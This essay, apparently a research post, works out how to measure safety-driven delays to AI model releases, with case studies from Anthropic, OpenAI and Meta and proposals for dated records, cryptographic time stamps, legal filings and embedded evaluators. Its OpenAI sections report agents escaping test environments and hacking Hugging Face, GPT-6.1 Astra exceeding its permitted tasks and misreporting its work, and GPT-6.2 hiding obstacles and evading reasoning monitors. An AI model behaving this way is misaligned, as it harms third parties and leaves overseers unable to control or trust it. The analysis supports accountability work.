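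Plans also slip for ordinary reasons. In July 2025 The Verge expected OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in early August, but noted that the company's dates often move because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5 in August, The Verge reports* (2025). The counterfactual release date is therefore the planned date plus the ordinary slip, meaning the number of days by which the launch would have been late anyway:

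attributable delay = actual release date − (planned date + ordinary slip)

Suppose a company planned to launch on 1 June, found a safety problem and launched on 1 July. If its launches usually run 12 days late, 18 days is a better estimate of the delay caused by the problem than the full 30.

Measuring a delay against the launch plan can also understate it, because companies leave time in the plan for the testing they expect to do. Suppose a model will be ready on day 180 and the company plans to launch it on day 200, after safety tests. The tests find a fault, and the model comes out on day 210. That is 10 days later than planned, but without any safety work the company would have launched on day 180, so safety work delayed the release by 30 days.

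Outsiders often learn of a launch plan only after the company has dropped it. The company can then describe a date it merely hoped for as a firm plan, and few outsiders can contradict it. OpenAI's plan to launch voice cloning in March 2024 was better evidence in this respect, because the company had told journalists about it in advance.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this that May in a profile of Amodei, *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025).

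Anthropic's red team was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and tested the model from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. Amodei joined by video call. The testers offered to work through the night, finish within 72 hours and keep to the release schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it "a little later than expected".

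The testers had to decide whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached AI Safety Level 3 in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, meaning it could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it had, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards and, until they were ready, might have had to weaken the model, block some answers or not release it. Because the model stayed at Level 2, Anthropic could launch it without building new safeguards.

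The hold therefore consisted of one task with a clear start and finish, which makes it unusually easy to place in the formula. The testing also probably overlapped with little other work on the model, since Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that it runs its safety evaluations once a model is fully trained.

The planned launch date is less certain. The testers thought 72 hours of work would fit the schedule, so the launch was at least three days away when they made the offer. If the tests took six days and Anthropic could have launched as soon as they ended, the delay was at most three days. But Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, a later retelling on a Ukrainian news site, says the hold lasted 10 days. It also says the team was still unsure about the model's safety after extensive analysis, though this might describe a point before the conclusion reported in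 Businessweek.

On 6 March, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) said the model had come out "last week", which means the last week of February. Ten days earlier was between about 14 and 18 February. If that was the planned launch date, the delay was the full 10 days. If it was the day of the warning, which fits "mid-February" slightly better, the planned launch was at least three days later and the delay was at most seven days. A range from a few days to 10 covers both readings.

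Neither account mentions another cause for the delay. Businessweek reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fallen behind on their largest and most expensive models, but Sonnet is a cheaper line. The testers' offer to give up sleep to protect the launch date is also evidence that nothing else was late, since they would have had no reason to make it if the company was going to miss the date anyway.

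The main weakness of this account is that Anthropic told the story itself, three months later, and it makes its chief executive look good. However, someone inventing a sacrifice would probably have claimed a delay longer than a few days. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. A scandal about biological weapons could have hurt Anthropic far more than a late launch, so a purely commercial company would probably have tested the model too. But it would probably have accepted the 72-hour version of the tests and kept its launch date.

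### The pauses in training

OpenAI's holds in 2026 are harder to sort out because the company paused training and delayed releases in the same months. In July its agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August OpenAI found that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which had not taken part in the July attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the attack and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

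The table separates the two kinds of hold and includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison.

| Hold | Planned date | What happened | Safety finding | Other possible causes | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Between about 14 and 21 February 2025 (estimate) | Released in the last week of February | Possible help with biological weapons | None reported | Amodei |
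| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Training was under way | Two-week pause, announced on 18 August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Legal risk | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | None published | On hold until 28 August 2026 | The attack, and Astra's hacking skills | Legal risk | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | None published | Rollout from 3 September 2026 | Possible "critical" hacking skills | Unfinished product, government review, servers | OpenAI and a White House official |
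| OpenAI's most capable models, in training and testing | Training was under way | Paused from 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Legal risk | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Never released | The model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | Quality, ordinary slip | Saachi Jain of OpenAI |

An outsider can measure a pause in training already under way without knowing a planned date. The training would have continued without the safety problem, so the delay to training is the time between stopping and restarting. Working out how much the pause delayed a later release is much harder.

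The first pause could have delayed GPT-6 Astra because it covered some of that model's training. Postponing the largest planned run could not have delayed it, because OpenAI intended that run for future versions of Astra, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Adding the wait for that run to the September release's delay would count a delay to a different model.

The pauses seem to have been real work stoppages. In early August, before OpenAI announced the two-week pause, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later described isolating risky training from the internet, removing vulnerable shared services and monitoring its models more closely. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and this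 use continues after the pause ends.

Still, any company whose agents had broken into other companies' systems would probably stop to fix the problem, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI would have lost some of those two weeks even if it cared only about profit, so its concern for safety probably caused a delay of less than two weeks.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences during the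 pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The pause lasted 11 days, but counting from its start to the announcement would give 33. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

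Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments that summer, according to its post of 31 August 2026. It had weakened its general promise to pause in February, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and argued that a developer that stopped alone might leave the world less safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that revision. The August pause therefore looks more like a voluntary decision than one required by a rule. As with OpenAI's training pauses, it is unclear from the pause alone whether any release date changed.

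The delay Amodei announced in November is easier to check because he gave both the old and new dates for the start of pre-training. Outsiders will be able to see in January whether Anthropic keeps to the new date.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in Astra. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous models. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

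The framework required OpenAI to put safeguards in place during development as well as before release, so the hold was less voluntary than Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. But the hold had a published condition for ending, though OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. The official's account is useful because it comes from outside the company and dates from the start of the hold. It also suggests that OpenAI had already planned a launch. But Axios described the timing of the release as unclear, and OpenAI gave no planned date in August or in *Path to Astra*.

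OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days, while the strongest hacking features would stay with a small group of testers. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that all paying customers had access by about 7 September, and that OpenAI had pushed the release back by "several weeks" while it rebuilt its safety tools.

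Without a planned release date, an outsider can only estimate a range for the delay. If everything except safety was ready on 7 August, the hold delayed the model by 27 days. If the earlier two-week training pause also held up the launch, the delay could have been as long as 41 days. If OpenAI was still finishing the model or arranging servers in early September, the delay was close to zero, though the White House official's account makes that unlikely.

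The delay may also have had at least one cause outside the company. The Trump administration was drawing up a process for evaluating models before release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take. OpenAI may have staggered the rollout because it was short of servers, but it could equally have done so as a precaution.

OpenAI reported strong results from its safeguards. In a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

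As with GPT-4, these figures compare the finished model with its predecessor, so they don't show how much the safeguards improved during the hold. OpenAI also admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, which is more useful evidence. It was apparently still adjusting them at release, as one would expect if they were the last task to finish.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

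The next version came closer to having a known launch date. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

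Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The cancellation is therefore well established, but the October date became public only with the news that OpenAI had abandoned it.

The training pause of 20 September and OpenAI's decision to cancel a model had separate causes. The company said the model that reached the internet was not the one it cancelled. The pause could still have slowed the final tests on GPT-6.1 Astra.

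GPT-6.1 Astra did not ship in October or November. OpenAI instead released smaller models from the same generation. Its list of releases dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 may have been developed from the cancelled model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* had reported that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model and that the work could shape later versions of GPT-6.

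The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra has no final length because customers never received the model. But customers waiting for a better Astra got one on 17 November, so the formula can be used to calculate how long they waited because of the alignment tests. The table allows for a planned launch on any day in October, and for the possibility that the 11-day training pause would have delayed the launch by 11 days even if the alignment tests had gone well.

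| Planned date | Ordinary slip or other delay | Counterfactual release | Attributable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | None | 1 October | 47 days |
| 1 October | 11 days | 12 October | 36 days |
| 31 October | None | 31 October | 17 days |
| 31 October | 11 days | 11 November | 6 days |
| 31 October | 17 days or more | 17 November or later | 0 days |

The delay could be anywhere from 0 to 47 days, but roughly two to seven weeks is more likely than close to zero. OpenAI launched Sol on 29 September and Terra in October, so it could release models of this generation at about the planned time. However, smaller models are easier to serve, and OpenAI's launch dates do slip.

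OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. It marketed GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price, so many customers had less need for a new Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly better than the version already on sale, OpenAI gave up little by cancelling it.

The alignment faults were also product faults. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want the agent to use outside services without permission or misreport its work. If a purely commercial OpenAI would have cancelled the model for the same reason, the attributable delay is zero, however long the actual delay was.

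However, Jain said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task, and that OpenAI was trying to keep that persistence without letting the model exceed its instructions. A company that cared only about sales might have accepted more of the risk to sell a more persistent agent. That makes the safety explanation plausible, but outsiders don't know how many sales OpenAI expected to lose because of the faults.

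If safety was the main reason, GPT-6.2 Astra should have been clearly better on the points that stopped its predecessor, but the evidence is mixed. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", apparently the company's name for hiding obstacles.

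OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its own work incompletely. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2, which had a related weakness. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2. OpenAI may also have been less willing to wait a second time, particularly as Anthropic was about to list its shares and GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's best Fable model on one test of professional work. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no scores. They could if OpenAI published the cancelled model's results on the tests it used for GPT-6.2.

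### Meta's Muse model

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that his company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Altman and Amodei called for slower AI development that month, so any developer could benefit from publicizing its caution. To test his claim, outsiders would need the launch date Meta had set before the concerns arose and evidence that the rest of the work was on schedule.

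Meta's record is a reason to ask for both. In May 2025, Businessweek listed Meta among the developers running late with their largest models, without attributing the delays to safety. Meta may well have had a real safety problem with Muse in 2026. But a company that often launches late has a long usual delay, which an outsider would have to subtract from any gap between Muse's planned and actual release dates.

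## Records that could settle future claims

Meta presumably has the dates that would test Zuckerberg's claim about Muse. For almost any model, an outsider could estimate the attributable delay from six dated records:

- the end of pre-training
- the first version that the developer judged good enough to sell
- the day enough servers were ready to run it for customers
- the planned launch date
- each safety finding, with the decision that followed
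- the release, listed separately for each group of users

The counterfactual release date, when the model would have come out without a safety delay, is roughly the first day on which the developer has a version worth selling, has enough servers and has reached its planned launch date. This estimate does not allow for ordinary schedule slips.

Suppose a developer finishes pre-training on 1 March, has a version good enough to sell on 10 May and has its servers ready on 25 May. It plans to launch on 1 June, but its testers find a fault on 28 May, and the model comes out on 6 July. The delay attributable to safety is the 35 days between the planned launch and the actual release.

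Using all three dates also makes cheating harder. If the same developer had recorded a launch date of 1 April that it knew it would miss, the hold would appear to have lasted 96 days. But the servers were not ready until 25 May, so the delay can't have been longer than 42 days, which is only a week more than the developer could claim with an honest date.

The date pre-training ended helps to check the other dates. If a developer says it had a version worth selling two days later, that version was probably a rough model that few customers would have wanted.

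| Record | Who has it now | How a developer could game it | What could expose the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | Training staff | Name an early checkpoint as the end | Logs of later training |
| First version good enough to sell | Product managers | Lower the standard afterwards | A standard set in advance, and a new test of the saved version |
| Servers ready | Infrastructure staff and cloud suppliers | Count servers meant for another model | The supplier's delivery dates |
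| Planned launch date | Managers, marketing staff and sometimes partners | Set an early date in order to miss it | Event bookings and customer contracts |
| Safety finding and decision | Safety staff and review boards | Cite an old or minor fault when the launch is already late | Test logs, and messages about other delays |
| Release | Everybody | Count a small trial as the release | Users' accounts of when they got access |

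Cloud suppliers and customers keep their own copies of some of these records, and a developer can't easily change those copies. But the planned release date and the judgement that a model is good enough to sell may exist only in the developer's own files.

### How a cryptographic time stamp works

A developer has good reason to hide a launch date from rivals until the launch. With a cryptographic time stamp, it can fix the plan now and reveal it later:

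1. The developer writes the plan in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.
3. The developer publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't alter the date, such as a newspaper or a public log.
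4. After the launch, it publishes the file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can put the file through the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

Without the random number, a rival could guess the plan. For example, if the file contained only a launch date in the coming year, the rival could quickly compute the fingerprints of all 365 possible dates and see which one matched.

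To swap plans later, the developer would need to prepare two files with the same fingerprint. For SHA-256, that should take about 2^128 attempts, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described time stamps for digital documents in 1991, and their company later printed fingerprints in the New York Times.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by the time the fingerprint was published, but not that the managers meant to follow the plan or that the product was ready. The developer could also publish fingerprints of twelve plans, one for each month, and later reveal only the one that supports its claim. To prevent this, it could publish one numbered fingerprint per model, add another whenever the plan changed, and promise to reveal them all.

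A fingerprint of the model itself would be more useful. If the developer published one for the version it saved on 10 May, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered that version since and compare it with the released model, the same test that would help with GPT-4's checkpoints. The public would not need to see the model.

A time stamp shows only the latest date by which a file must have existed, so it can't reveal that a developer finished a model early and recorded it late. Research on verifying training runs might help. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers save regular checkpoints and list the data they used between them. An auditor could then repeat a few stretches of training and compare the results with the saved checkpoints. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor must tolerate small differences. Later researchers found ways to exploit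 that tolerance to forge a training record.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of its training. Such logs could show when pre-training stopped and whether the developer kept improving the model during a claimed safety hold. But they would require modified chip software and inspectors with access to data centres, which is a lot to set up just to check launch dates.

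### Dates that the laws put on record

Several laws already require developers to record some dates, although lawmakers were thinking about dangerous models and not about late ones.

The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model meets the act's test for systemic risk, or once they know it will. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Companies plan their computing in advance, so a notice may arrive long before training ends. The notice shows that a large model was in development, but not when it was ready. The Commission is to publish a list of these models, but not the notices. Developers must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request, including the release date.

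OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories normally send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They also estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. That estimate is a record made at the time, but it doesn't cover when the company will sell the model.

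California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report, including the release date, when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A release to selected customers should count as deployment, because the law covers making a model available to third parties for use. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could cover a model that the company withheld from sale, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

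SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, so a company that falsely claimed to have delayed a model over biological weapons might break the law. The law bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks when they report violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

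New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. Auditors could check the dates behind a hold only if the developer had recorded them and they fell within the audit's scope.

| Source | Most useful date | Is it public? | Does it cover a model never released? |
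|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk test | The list of models is, but not the notice | Possibly, if the developer cancels after giving notice |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety report | Not in full | Usually not, because the report is due at release |
| SB 53, public report | Release date | Yes | No |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Dates of risk assessments, if included | No | Yes, if the developer uses the model internally |
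| RAISE Act | Incident report | Not in full | Possibly, if the incident involves such a model |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its planned launch date or the day its servers were ready. The public also can't read the best legal record of a withheld model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testers who get access that late can't know when the model first became good enough to sell or whether the launch date moved.

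In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. That month the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It is voluntary and does not settle payment, access or reporting.

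Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

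Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives information about computing and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly for commercial reasons. The company offers evaluators deep access instead, so METR may be able to see the dates that outsiders most need and can't get, including when pre-training ended and when servers were ready.

The first test could come soon. METR's access began 46 days before Amodei announced the delay to the next model's pre-training. If METR saw the original schedule before he changed it, METR could confirm the delay without relying on his account.

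OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of risk assessment staff | Narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
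| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Limits on what outside assessors can publish could keep evidence about a safety hold from the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce may publish results only about released models, so it couldn't publish its findings on a model that OpenAI cancelled. The full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that late servers would have delayed a release anyway, OpenAI could decline to confirm it,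 though Apollo could then tell the public that OpenAI had declined.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. Old chat messages are among the most likely places to find a launch date that managers later abandoned. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

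The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its own access is not "employee-like".

Fear may also keep employees from talking. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

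METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that outsiders can produce dated records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March for the report. Such a record can cover a model before its release, or one that is never released.

METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages omitted from the public report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. When METR updated its review, it kept both versions and explained the differences in an appendix. OpenAI could have done the same when it changed the figure in GPT-4's system card from eight months to six.

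Evaluators could check claims about release dates without changing their method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Apollo was writing about models that might escape control, but a claim such as "We delayed this model by three weeks for safety" is also specific enough to check this way.

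Courts may get access to more records than outsiders invited by developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. If the case proceeds, the state could demand internal schedules and messages, though it would look for evidence of harm and might never ask about delays.

### What Anthropic told investors

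On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a preliminary prospectus, which describes a company to potential investors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Investors can sue over misleading statements in a final prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an interview.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports the company's warning that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain models already on sale "at significant expense".

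These passages describe what might go wrong, and none gives the length or cost of a past hold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and he took the filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow the pace of development on its own. Five weeks later Amodei announced the six-week delay.

Anthropic's public and financial statements would be worth comparing if both gave figures for lost sales. A company may want its sacrifice to look large to the public, but it wants its lost sales to look small to investors. The same estimate given to both would be more believable than an estimate given to only one.

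### Objections to keeping and sharing the records

Trade secrets caused disputes even before the evaluators started work. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV. But once a model is on sale, rivals gain little from learning that the developer had planned to launch it a month earlier. Server records reveal more, because they hint at how much computing capacity a company has. A developer could publish the date it had enough servers without saying how many.

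Security is a better reason to keep safety findings secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help criminals. But to calculate a delay, outsiders need only the date of the finding, a broad description of the risk and the decision that followed. The developer could show the details to an evaluator or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Giving evaluators inside access adds to the risk of leaks, which is why OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff.

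The six records would cost little to keep, but hiring skilled people to check them is expensive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay for the evaluators' work. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business is evaluating Anthropic's models, and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A small developer that can't afford an evaluator could still publish time stamps at almost no cost.

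Record-keeping might also slow decisions or make them less honest. Staff may soften their findings if they expect outsiders to read them, and managers may avoid writing down a launch date. Developers can reduce the pressure to soften findings by sharing the records only after release, but a lawyer could still demand the records in a lawsuit. It is harder to stop managers from leaving out dates, although a large company can hardly book servers, brief partners and plan a marketing campaign without writing a date down somewhere. A developer worried about candour could begin by time-stamping the launch plan and the first version worth selling, since neither requires anyone to write an opinion about safety.
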